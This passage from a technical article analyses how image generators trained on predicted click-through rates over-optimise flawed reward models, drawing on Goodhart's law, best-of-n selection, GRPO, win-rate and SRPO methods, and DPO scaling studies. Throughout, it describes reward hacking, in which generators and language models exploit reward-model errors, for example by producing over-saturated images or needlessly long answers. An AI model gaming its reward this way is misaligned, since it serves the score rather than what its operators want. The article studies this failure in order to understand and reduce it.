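| Fine-tuning on popular images | 43.1 | 11.2% |
| Better captions, no training | 43.8 | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement learning and better captions | 46.1 | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning and better captions | 46.6 | 20.3% |

Better captions helped more than either kind of training, which fits Chen and colleagues' reason for training the prompt model. But a new caption may also describe a different scene, and reinforcement learning might have achieved more with a longer run. Fine-tuning can also change an image model a great deal. On the captions of popular tweets, it raised the predicted engagement of images from a newer model, SDXL at 512 pixels, from 48.9 to 73.9. Part of that gain probably made up for a weak starting point, because SDXL scored below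 the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same captions before fine-tuning.

All these scores come from the "oracle" version of EngageNet, so the table, like the Engagement Arena, cannot show whether real users would like the images more.

A second reward in the same paper has a more obvious loophole. Software turns each generated picture into a written list of its colours, tones and objects. Another version of EngageNet then gives a probability for each piece of text in the list, and the reward is the sum of these probabilities. A longer list adds more terms to the sum, so a cluttered picture can score higher than a simple one because it takes more words to describe. During training this reward rose by about 5% for the captions of popular images, from 242.5 to 254.9, and longer lists could account for some of the rise.

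### Passing gradients through the sampler

Reinforcement learning has to discover by trial which pictures score well. If the reward model is differentiable, calculus can provide the direction of improvement. Clark and colleagues' DRaFT, which Khurana and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, calculates how the reward responds to each part of the finished picture and carries this information back through the denoising steps to the model's weights θ:

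∂r/∂θ = ( ∂r/∂image ) · ( ∂image/∂θ )

The first factor has an entry for every colour value of every pixel, which is 786,432 entries for a 512 by 512 picture, while DDPO uses a single number. This makes learning much faster, but the gradient follows the reward model's errors as precisely as what it has learned correctly. Researchers have known since 2013 that gradients can be used to find barely noticeable changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. DRaFT changes the image model's weights, not the pixels, so it can use only patterns that the model can learn to draw. Clark and colleagues applied DRaFT to scores for beauty and human preference. None of the click-trained image systems described so far uses it.

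### Selecting without training, and selecting again and again

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates n pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator's weights. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reward models for human ratings, on a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. With 50 pictures per prompt from the generator SD-Turbo, selection with the paper's own reward model scored 64.5% on the benchmark, compared with 62.4% for the next best reward model.

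Best-of-n can still amplify an error. If 2% of the lipstick pictures have a running track and the reward model always ranks those pictures highest, best-of-n picks one 4% of the time with two candidates, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. However, selection can only return pictures the generator could already make, and the KL divergence of the selected pictures' distribution from the original generator's is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.9 for fifty candidates. The shop can also undo the effect by switching selection off.

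CG4CTR, the Shopee system, repeats the selection and trains on the results. For each product, its prompt model chooses words from a fixed vocabulary, and Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from them. The reward model predicts a CTR for each picture, and the system keeps the top five. Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds, alternating between two kinds of training. In one, the system uses the top five pictures to train a LoRA correction to Stable Diffusion. In the other, it trains the prompt model, using the top five as positive examples and the other five as negative ones.

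Each round starts from where the last one ended, so a preference can build up. Suppose again that 2% of lipstick pictures have a running track, that the reward model ranks those pictures above all others, and that each LoRA update reproduces exactly the mix of pictures it trained on. Keeping the top half then nearly doubles the share of pictures with tracks, and five LoRA updates take it from 2% to about 62%. The LoRA loss only trains the model to reproduce the kept pictures and has no penalty for moving away from the original model. The prompt model has some protection, because 90% of the weight in its loss goes to labels from clicks and only 10% to the reward model's predictions.

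In five product categories, the generated images' CTR exceeded that of the sellers' original images by 4.2% with the first versions of the two components, 8.1% after five rounds and 10.4% after ten. The second five rounds added less than the first five (2.3 points against 3.9), but overall CTR had not begun to fall by the tenth.

### Words, weights and pixels

Training only the prompt model limits the search to backgrounds that words can specify and that an unchanged image model can draw. This keeps out strange textures but not the lipstick on the running track, because that is an ordinary picture with an unsuitable setting. CAIG doesn't restrict the prompt model's vocabulary, so its prompts can specify a running track. In CG4CTR, Yang and colleagues limit the search further by removing "entity nouns" from the vocabulary, so prompts can include "golden" or "minimalistic" but probably can't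 specify a running track.

Training an image model's weights against a reward can make it ignore its prompt. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against HPSv3, a reward model for human ratings, and the generator tended towards photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt. When prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. In an advertising system, the prompt model could write "dressing table in soft light" for the lipstick and the image model could still generate something else. Since one image model serves every product, the same bias could affect the backgrounds for the shoes and the office chairs.

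Reward gradients can change finer details of an image than the other methods can, including textures that raise the predicted CTR and that no photographer would produce. These changes are also the hardest to catch. A reviewer who reads "running track at dawn" in the description of a lipstick picture can reject the idea before the generator renders it, but a faint pattern in the wood of a dressing table isn't in the description and may be invisible in the picture.

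## How the predicted score and the goal come apart

A generator trained to raise predicted CTR can learn to add a faint texture to an image or put a running track behind a lipstick because the reward model gives images with these features too high a score. Such errors have four main causes in generated advertisements: the reward model's scores contain random error, the generator produces images unlike those in the click log, some features accompany clicks without causing them, and the reward omits part of what the shop wants. More click data helps with only some of these.

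David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published the usual classification of such failures in 2018, with four variants of Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them: regressional Goodhart comes from the difference between the proxy and the goal, extremal Goodhart from a relationship that changes at extreme values, causal Goodhart from a correlation without a causal link, and adversarial Goodhart from people who game the proxy. Random error falls under regressional Goodhart, unfamiliar images under extremal Goodhart, and coincidental features under causal Goodhart. No variant is specific to a proxy that omits part of the goal. Adversarial Goodhart matters little here, because the training loops of CAIG and CG4CTR go wrong without anyone gaming the reward model, although a seller who knew the model's weaknesses could design photographs to exploit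 them.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose the generator makes sixteen pictures of the lipstick, all on dressing tables in soft light. They differ in small ways, such as the angle of the mirror, and the reward model gives them different scores partly for reasons unrelated to clicks. The picture with the highest score is probably a little better than average, but its high score is also partly due to luck.

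Pair accuracy gives a rough idea of how much is luck. Assume that predicted and measured appeal are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and are linearly related, with a correlation of ρ. For two random images of the lipstick, the reward model picks the one with the higher measured CTR if the two differences, in prediction and in measurement, have the same sign. The probability of this is

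A = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

and solving for the correlation gives

ρ = sin( π · (A − 0.5) ).

CAIG's pair accuracy of 58.6% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.27 between the proxy and measured appeal. The best of sixteen random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen pictures raises the proxy by that amount on average, but raises measured appeal by only 0.27 times as much, or about 0.47 standard deviations.

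If the CTRs of the lipstick pictures average 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, choosing with a perfect reward model would give a picture with a CTR of 1.76% on average, compared with 1.57% for CAIG's reward model. The next table gives the results for other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Gain in predicted appeal (standard deviations) | Gain in measured appeal (standard deviations) |
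|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.87 |

Both columns keep rising. Noise of this kind shrinks the gains but never reverses them, however many candidates the shop compares. Gao and colleagues prove this for a proxy X̂ that is the sum of the true reward X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed:

E[ X | X̂ = x̂ ] = E[X] + ( x̂ − E[X] − E[Z] ) · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

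The fraction at the end can't be negative, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. If CAIG's score had this form, a correlation of 0.27 would make the fraction about 0.07, and we would expect only 7% of any predicted advantage to be real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A shop that multiplied every predicted advantage by 0.07 would stop overestimating its gains on average, but it would still choose the same pictures.

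The proof relies on very large errors being very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Suppose the reward model accidentally gives an enormous score to one lipstick picture in a thousand. Such a picture turns up 1.6% of the time with sixteen candidates and 63% of the time with a thousand. When it does, the shop chooses it and gets a picture of average appeal. The extra selection therefore lowers the expected gain from about 0.46 standard deviations with sixteen candidates to about 0.32 with a thousand.

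Two complications push the estimate of 0.47 in opposite directions. The first is that the labels are noisy, so the correlation of 0.27 understates how well the reward model tracks true appeal. If half the variance in measured CTR were chance, the correlation with true CTR would be 0.38, and the best of sixteen would gain 0.67 standard deviations of true appeal. The gain in percentage points of CTR would stay the same, because true CTRs vary less than measured ones, but it would be a larger share of what a perfect reward model could achieve.

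The shift to generated images, by contrast, probably makes the reward model less accurate. Chen and colleagues measured pair accuracy on existing advertisements and left out pairs with nearly equal CTRs. Sixteen images from one generator are probably more alike than the pairs they tested, and so harder to rank. The images may also contain things that the reward model has never scored.

### Images unlike those in the log

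Suppose the backgrounds in the lipstick's click log have a colour saturation between 30 and 60 on a scale of 100, and the CTR rises steadily from 1.2% to 1.5% over that range. A reward model that extends this straight line predicts 1.9% at full saturation. But a fully saturated background glares so much that customers overlook the lipstick, and only 0.8% of them click. The reward model's predictions were accurate for every picture in the log, but the generator has gone past the saturation at which the linear trend holds.

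Gao and colleagues describe the same error in text. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. They had seen language models write very long answers where people wanted short ones.

*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can come suddenly. A shop that monitored its reward model by testing it on old advertisements would get no warning, because pair accuracy on the log would stay at 58.6% even as the generator moved further from the log.

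Reward models for human ratings show how the score might drift from the goal. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that these models often put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centred on people. Each can improve an ordinary picture. But in an experiment from *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score from HPSv2, a reward model for human preferences, kept rising while image quality collapsed around training step 160, with severe over-saturation.

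An image can also be unlike any in the log without being extreme, such as the lipstick on the running track. The reward model scores it using what it learned from shoes, but its training didn't test whether that works for lipstick.

### Features that accompany clicks

Sales can bias a click log much as page placement does, because sellers often redecorate their advertisements for a sale. Suppose a shop's customers click on 3% of lipstick advertisements during sales, when the lipstick is cheaper, and on 1.5% at other times, whatever the background. Pictures with gold ribbons get 80% of their impressions during sales, and plain pictures get 20% of theirs. The log then shows a CTR of 2.7% for pictures with ribbons and 1.8% for plain ones.

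The reward model learns to predict a 50% higher CTR for images with ribbons, so the generator puts ribbons on every lipstick all year round. Actual clicks do not change, because the ribbons had appeared during discount sales, and the lower prices caused the extra clicks.

This error is harder to find than a bad extrapolation because the reward model describes the log correctly. Pictures with ribbons had a higher CTR, and using ribbons to predict clicks improves pair accuracy on a test set from the same log. Only images shown at random would expose the error.

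Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to behave much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Some of the optimisation goes into a useless feature, but the feature does no harm by itself. In an advertisement it can still do indirect harm, for example if the ribbons crowd the lipstick into a corner. The attributes that Zhang and colleagues found to predict CTR may also be correlated with clicks without causing them. Font effects came first, but sellers may well add eye-catching lettering when they have a discount to announce, and the discount could be what attracts the clicks.

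When people compare two generated pictures, the better one often has a nicer style, fewer flaws and a closer match to the prompt all at once. Su and colleagues argue that a reward model can therefore predict people's choices from the style and hardly learn to check the content. They tested this by giving reward models one picture and two captions, only one of them correct, so the models could not choose by style. PickScore, another reward model for human preferences, chose correctly in 50.6% of the tests on where objects are and 54.6% of those on how they are arranged, against 50% for guessing.

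Preference training can weaken skills that a model already had, so starting from a better model does not solve the problem. HPSv3, for example, began as the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Su and colleagues' tests, HPSv3 predicted people's choices more accurately than the original model (66.8% against 56.6%) but was less accurate on the arrangement test (66.9% against 83.4%). CAIG's reward model also began as a general-purpose model, and training on clicks may likewise have weakened its ability to recognise what is in a picture. Pair accuracy would not reveal this if clicks in the log can be predicted from style.

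### What the reward leaves out

A reward model could predict clicks perfectly and still lead the generator to produce the wrong backgrounds, because the shop also wants the background to suit the lipstick. Suppose a description of the background has room for ten details, some eye-catching, such as neon lights, and others suited to the product, such as a mirror. Let x be the number of eye-catching details and y = 10 − x the number of suitable ones. Each extra detail of a kind adds less than the last, so let the proxy, predicted clicks, be √x and the goal be √x + √y.

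| Eye-catching details (x) | Suitable details (y) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Suitability, √y, falls with each row of the table. At first the extra clicks outweigh this loss, so the goal rises along with the proxy. Beyond five eye-catching details the goal falls, and going from nine to ten raises the proxy by 0.16 but lowers the goal by 0.84. A longer click log would not change these numbers, because nothing in the example is random and every eye-catching detail really does attract clicks.

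The decline depends on the description having limited length and on the details that attract clicks differing from those that suit the product. Without a length limit, the generator could add the neon lights and keep the mirror. If the same details attracted clicks and suited the product, training on clicks alone would improve both clicks and suitability. The existing advertisements may wrongly suggest that attraction and suitability go together, because sellers usually choose suitable backgrounds and the log contains few cases where the two conflict.

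In CAIG, when Chen and colleagues trained the prompt model on predicted clicks alone, human judges found a smaller share of the backgrounds suitable for the product. A click reward also doesn't measure whether people buy the product after clicking.

A proxy that omits part of the goal does not clearly belong to one type of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues discuss such omissions under extremal Goodhart and cite earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that ignores some features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses whatever the optimisation method. *Embedded Agency* illustrates regressional Goodhart with a team that drafts basketball players by height alone, which is also an omission. Both descriptions fit the table, where the proxy is incomplete but useful in the upper rows, like height in basketball, and optimising it further does harm in the lower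 rows.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

In a real system the causes act together. Gao and colleagues measured their combined effect in 2022, with language models from the GPT-3 series. A reward model with six billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, learned from these labels and served as proxies. The distance from the starting model is d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward followed one curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

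R_best-of-n(d) = d · ( α − β · d )

R_RL(d) = d · ( α − β · ln d )

Here α is the early benefit of optimisation and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. Both differ between the two methods. The selection curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the selection formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. The prediction held up, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

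"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α relative to the proxy's prediction to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than selection to get the same improvement. The KL divergence at which selection starts to lower the true reward is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training a prompt model.

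CAIG trains its prompt model with DPO rather than either of these methods. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as a stand-in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in d. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall in true reward than for the exact shape of the curve.

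Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model optimisation as choosing among independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons, much like choosing among the sixteen lipstick pictures. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

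σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of at most 1.84, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, a little above the 1.77 that a perfect reward model would gain.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the data limit only slightly. If p is 1, collecting ten times as many comparisons as CAIG's 1.15 million would raise it by only about 8%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a model's allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

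Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that selection reached. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. With larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better. Under both rules, returns diminish quickly. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences, or on a model whose weights change during training.

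These curves all come from experiments with text. Gao and colleagues also point out that they measure only part of the problem, because the true reward in their experiments is whatever produced the labels. In the shop, the labels are clicks, so such a curve would show how the measured CTR rises and falls as the predicted CTR climbs. It would not show that the lipstick is standing on a running track, so the distance that gets the most clicks may already be too far to produce images the shop wants.

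### Loss of content and loss of variety

The clearest measurements of over-optimised image generators come from rewards based on human ratings or aesthetic scores, not clicks. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two symptoms in Stable Diffusion 1.5. One is semantic collapse, in which the pictures no longer show anything recognisable from the prompt. The other is diversity collapse, in which the pictures become more and more alike.

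The generator was trained on either a beauty score or HPSv2. Human preference models that consider the prompt were used to track content, and the average visual distance between pairs of pictures was used to track variety. The gradient-based method DRaFT reached high beauty scores, but its content and variety scores fell sharply. Pictures from four successive stages of training show objects dissolving into abstract textures and backgrounds becoming more alike. DDPO, which uses only the reward's value, reached lower beauty scores and also lost variety quickly.

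A second experiment shows that a high score can carry little information about a picture. Kang and colleagues compared their method, SQDF, with an earlier one called SEIKO.

| Version of each method | Beauty score | Match with the prompt (ImageReward) | Variety (DreamSim distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The beauty scores are almost equal, but SEIKO's pictures match their prompts far worse than the other method's and have less than half the variety. The comparison leaves out the untrained generator, so we cannot tell how much prompt match or variety either method lost. The measures of content are also reward models, with the weaknesses that Su and colleagues found.

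Diversity collapse can happen because the reward doesn't measure variety. It scores each picture separately, so twenty copies of the best picture get the same total reward as twenty different pictures that score equally well. A shop could end up with the same marble washstand behind every lipstick on the page, each image with a high predicted CTR. In CAIG, the collapse would affect only the background, because the system keeps the original product.

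In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that how the images get worse depends on the reward. They trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards in turn. With HPS, a reward for human preference, the colours became vivid and then unrealistic, and the images matched their prompts less well. With a reward from an object detector, the generator produced simple scenes with the object in the middle, and the scores for beauty and human preference fell. But distorted rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under every reward they tried.

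They then checked whether the rewards could detect such flaws. People sorted images into 202 pairs, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is no better than guessing. The beauty score did so in only 84 pairs (42%), so training on it would be more likely to add such flaws than to remove them.

The same paper also has evidence that training did more good than harm. On a benchmark that combines match with the prompt, realism and beauty, the generator's score rose from 0.28 to 0.36 after training on HPS, and all three parts improved. A generator can develop obvious faults and still be better overall, especially if it started out weak, so a shop that saw over-saturated backgrounds would need to compare them with the old ones before deciding that training had failed.

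There is less evidence from people's ratings. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generators as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) comes closest to demonstrating this. In its human evaluation, a new training method designed to resist reward hacking had a 70% win rate for image quality when PickScore was the reward, and the study notes that optimising PickScore "tends to sacrifice image quality". But a win rate only compares one set of pictures with another. Showing that ratings fall as the score rises would require people to rate pictures from the same generator at several stages of training, starting with the untrained version.

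## What relative comparison corrects and what it misses

CAIG trains its prompt model on which of two lipstick pictures won, and GRPO compares each picture's score with those of the others in its group. These comparisons remove some of the reward model's errors before they reach the generator, but not errors that favour particular backgrounds.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the reward model gives picture i of the lipstick the score

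s_i = t_i + c + e_i,

where t_i is the score the picture deserves, c is an error common to every picture of the lipstick, and e_i is an error that affects only this one. For two pictures, subtraction gives

s₁ − s₂ = (t₁ − t₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

and the common error is gone. It might have come from a month in which lipsticks sold unusually well, so that the reward model overrates all lipstick pictures. Training on the raw scores would then make any description the prompt model happened to try more probable, good or bad, and this would average out only over many attempts.

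The scale of the scores stops mattering too. A reward model that exaggerates every difference tenfold still picks the same winner in each pair.

Comparing two pictures does not correct an error that favours one of them. Suppose a picture of a marble washstand should score 0.70 and one with a glaring pink backdrop 0.67, but the reward model adds 0.05 to the second for its saturated colour. The pink backdrop then wins by 0.72 to 0.70 every time the two are compared. The saturation bonus cancels only if both pictures are equally saturated.

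Comparing two pictures cancels the real faults they share along with the scoring errors they share. If both pictures show the lipstick on a running track, the pair can only train the prompt model to favour the better track. If the model came to write "running track" for every lipstick, none of the pairs it produced could correct that.

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, describe a similar problem with preference pairs. A generator learns little from two good pictures because both already meet the criteria, and two poor ones give it no good example to follow. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, therefore compares good example pictures with the generator's current output. PickScore rated Diffusion-DRO's pictures above those of competing methods in more than 70% of comparisons, although PickScore is also a reward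 model with known weaknesses. A shop whose generator keeps producing running tracks could use its best existing lipstick photographs as examples for the generator to learn from.

### Small differences, large updates

GRPO converts the scores in a group into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each picture:

A_i = ( s_i − mean ) / standard deviation

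Suppose four pictures of the lipstick score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.70, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 would produce the same advantages. Ignoring the size of the score differences is useful if the reward model exaggerates them, but here it means that four pictures with nearly equal scores change the generator as much as four with very different scores.

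Random differences in score largely cancel over many groups, but a tiny, consistent bonus for saturated colour does not. When the pictures in a group are similar, little else may separate their scores, and dividing by the spread of those scores then turns the tiny bonus into a full-sized update.

*Pref-GRPO* calls this an "illusory advantage" and shows that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores. A comparison of two reward models for human preferences offers some evidence that this matters. Within a group, scores from HPSv2 lie closer together than scores from UnifiedReward, and the generator trained on HPSv2 deteriorated sooner. But the comparison covers only two reward models, and they differ in other ways too. Training on UnifiedReward made pictures unnaturally dark as the score rose. Capping the advantages would make the updates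 smaller, but they would still push the generator towards saturated or dark pictures.

### Win rates in place of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of G pictures, and a reward model that compares two pictures at a time judges every pair. The win rate of picture i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

w_i = ( number of other pictures that i beats ) / ( G − 1 )

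The best picture in a group gets a win rate near 1 and the worst near 0, even if their scores would have been close. *Pref-GRPO* argues that this wider spread prevents the illusory advantage.

That argument is incomplete because the method still divides by the standard deviation of the win rates. If a tie counts as half a win, the four lipstick pictures' scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 become win rates of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41, exactly as before. Win rates do help with extreme scores. In a group of eight, one picture with an extremely high score can reach an advantage of 2.65, while the highest advantage from win rates is 1.53 if there are no ties. A picture that exploits the reward model therefore has less influence on the update.

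The experiments used FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with 5,000 training prompts and eight pictures per prompt. One version converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates, which separates the effect of win rates from the effect of a different reward model. The table shows results on two benchmarks that measure whether pictures contain what the prompt describes.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
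|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise reward model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

On UniGenBench, the full method gained 5.84 points over training on UnifiedReward's scores, but converting those scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 points. The other 5.14 came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, a different reward model that also compares images in pairs instead of scoring them individually. *Pref-GRPO* concludes that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor, because the converted scores already removed much of the drift towards dark pictures. The example pictures support this conclusion, but the benchmark scores suggest that a better reward model mattered more.

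The method also tolerates random mistakes. When the experimenters reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. A shop's reward model would be a harder test, since it may well overrate the same backgrounds each time. Win rates would not correct such mistakes, because a judge biased towards saturated colour gives the highest win rate to the most saturated picture.

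Comparing all pairs takes longer than scoring each picture once. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and the time to compute rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With groups of sixteen, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### One picture under two texts

Comparing two scores of the same picture can remove a bias towards saturated colour that comparing two pictures leaves in place. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). The paper lists colour biases in three common reward models for human preferences: HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple pictures, and ImageReward to overexposed areas.

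Reward models of this kind turn the picture x and its text into vectors, f(x) and C, and base the score on their product. SRPO adds a wanted property to the text for one score, such as "realistic photo", and an unwanted property for the other, such as "CG render" (a computer-generated look). The reward is the difference:

r(x) = f(x) · C₁ − f(x) · C₂ = f(x) · ( C₁ − C₂ )

Suppose a lipstick picture scores 0.30 as a realistic photo and 0.27 as a CG render. Making the background bright pink adds 0.05 to both scores, so the difference stays at 0.03 and the generator is not rewarded for the pink. If the reward model linked saturated colour specifically with realistic photos, it might add 0.05 to the first score but only 0.02 to the second. The difference would then grow to 0.06, and the generator would still get a bonus of 0.03 for the pink.

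Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators then rated pictures from 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table shows the ordinary HPSv2.1 score and the share of ratings that were "excellent".

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | Realism excellent | Overall excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
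| ReFL (reward gradients) | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT (reward gradients) | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO (a form of GRPO) | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align (SRPO without the subtraction) | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The first four training methods raised the score, but people rated their pictures lower overall than those of the untrained generator. SRPO did not change the ordinary score, yet the share of excellent ratings rose more than fivefold. Direct-Align passes gradients through the denoising steps in the same way as SRPO but did no better than the others, which suggests that the subtraction produced most of SRPO's improvement. People rated pictures made from general prompts, and nobody has tested whether such pictures attract clicks.

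SRPO had an advantage on realism because its wanted text was "realistic photo" and the annotators rated realism. But adding words about realism to the untrained generator's prompts did not close the gap, so SRPO did more than a better prompt could.

The subtraction works only if the reward model has learned what both texts mean. "Painting" was the most common style word in HPSv2.1's training data, and it gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is rare there, and training towards it left grid-like patterns in the pictures. Shen and colleagues also warn that some texts may push the generator in an unintended direction. A shop could try "lipstick" as the wanted text and "running shoes" as the unwanted one, which should lower the reward for running tracks behind lipsticks. But if the reward model's training images showed tracks only behind shoes, it might have learned too little about lipsticks for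 the difference to be useful.

### Preferences without a size

DPO has weaknesses that do not depend on the reward model. One is that its pairs leave out the margin of each win.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, a paper from Zhejiang University, put the margin back. Their method, PNAPO, trains image generators with a version of DPO that multiplies β by a factor depending on the gap δ between the two scores:

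f(δ) = 2 · σ(δ) − 1

A gap of 0.1 gives a factor of about 0.05, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.76. At the start of training, update size is proportional to β, so the pair with the larger gap changes the generator about fifteen times as much.

On its own, this factor raised the median HPSv2.1 score from 31.08 to 31.66 and the PickScore from 23.06 to 23.16. The larger gain is on HPSv2.1, which was also used to calculate the score gaps for training. The factor also makes the scale of the scores matter again, a problem that comparison had removed. If the reward model exaggerates the difference between a saturated and a plain background, PNAPO gives that pair extra weight.

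### How both descriptions can lose

DPO's loss depends only on how much more probable the winner has become relative to the loser. Suppose "dressing table" beats "running track" for the lipstick, and the reference model gives each a probability of 10%. The loss then depends only on how the ratio between those two probabilities changes, and is unaffected by what happens to the other descriptions, which share the remaining 80%.

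| | Dressing table | Running track | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Outcome A | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Outcome B | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% |

In both outcomes the dressing table is twenty times as probable as the track, so the loss is the same. But in outcome B the prompt model rarely writes "dressing table". It usually writes something that no preference pair covers, which could be a marble washstand or a car park.

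*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* proves that when preference pairs contradict each other, a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still move probability to outputs outside those pairs. If the dressing table wins one comparison with the track and loses another, the loss is lowest when the two have gained or lost probability equally, and a third description can take almost all the probability. Click labels often contradict each other when images have few impressions. In a small test with a single preference pair, DPO and two related methods all made the sequences in the pair less probable and moved probability to sequences outside the data.

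Output can improve even as the winner's probability falls. In the same paper's experiments with language models, answers at first improved in quality as the preferred answers became less probable, and declined only later. CAIG also has some protection, because the prompt model writes new descriptions in every round. If car parks become common, they will appear in the next round's pairs, and the reward model can score them lower if it detects the problem.

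### Over-optimisation without a reward model

When Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022, the language models were exploiting a separate reward model. DPO doesn't need one, but the language models in the 2024 experiments still got worse after a point. They had one to seven billion parameters and learned to summarise Reddit posts, and the experiments used seven values of β to train them.

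With a loose limit on movement away from the reference model, most training runs peaked after a quarter of the data and were getting worse before they had used every pair once. The largest model degraded less than the smallest. IPO, a related method, also degraded less because its loss targets a fixed margin between winner and loser instead of always rewarding a larger one.

During DPO training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was closely related to the quality of the summaries it wrote. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

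These experiments used text and are two years old, but a similar problem has since appeared in advertising, where the labels came from real clicks.

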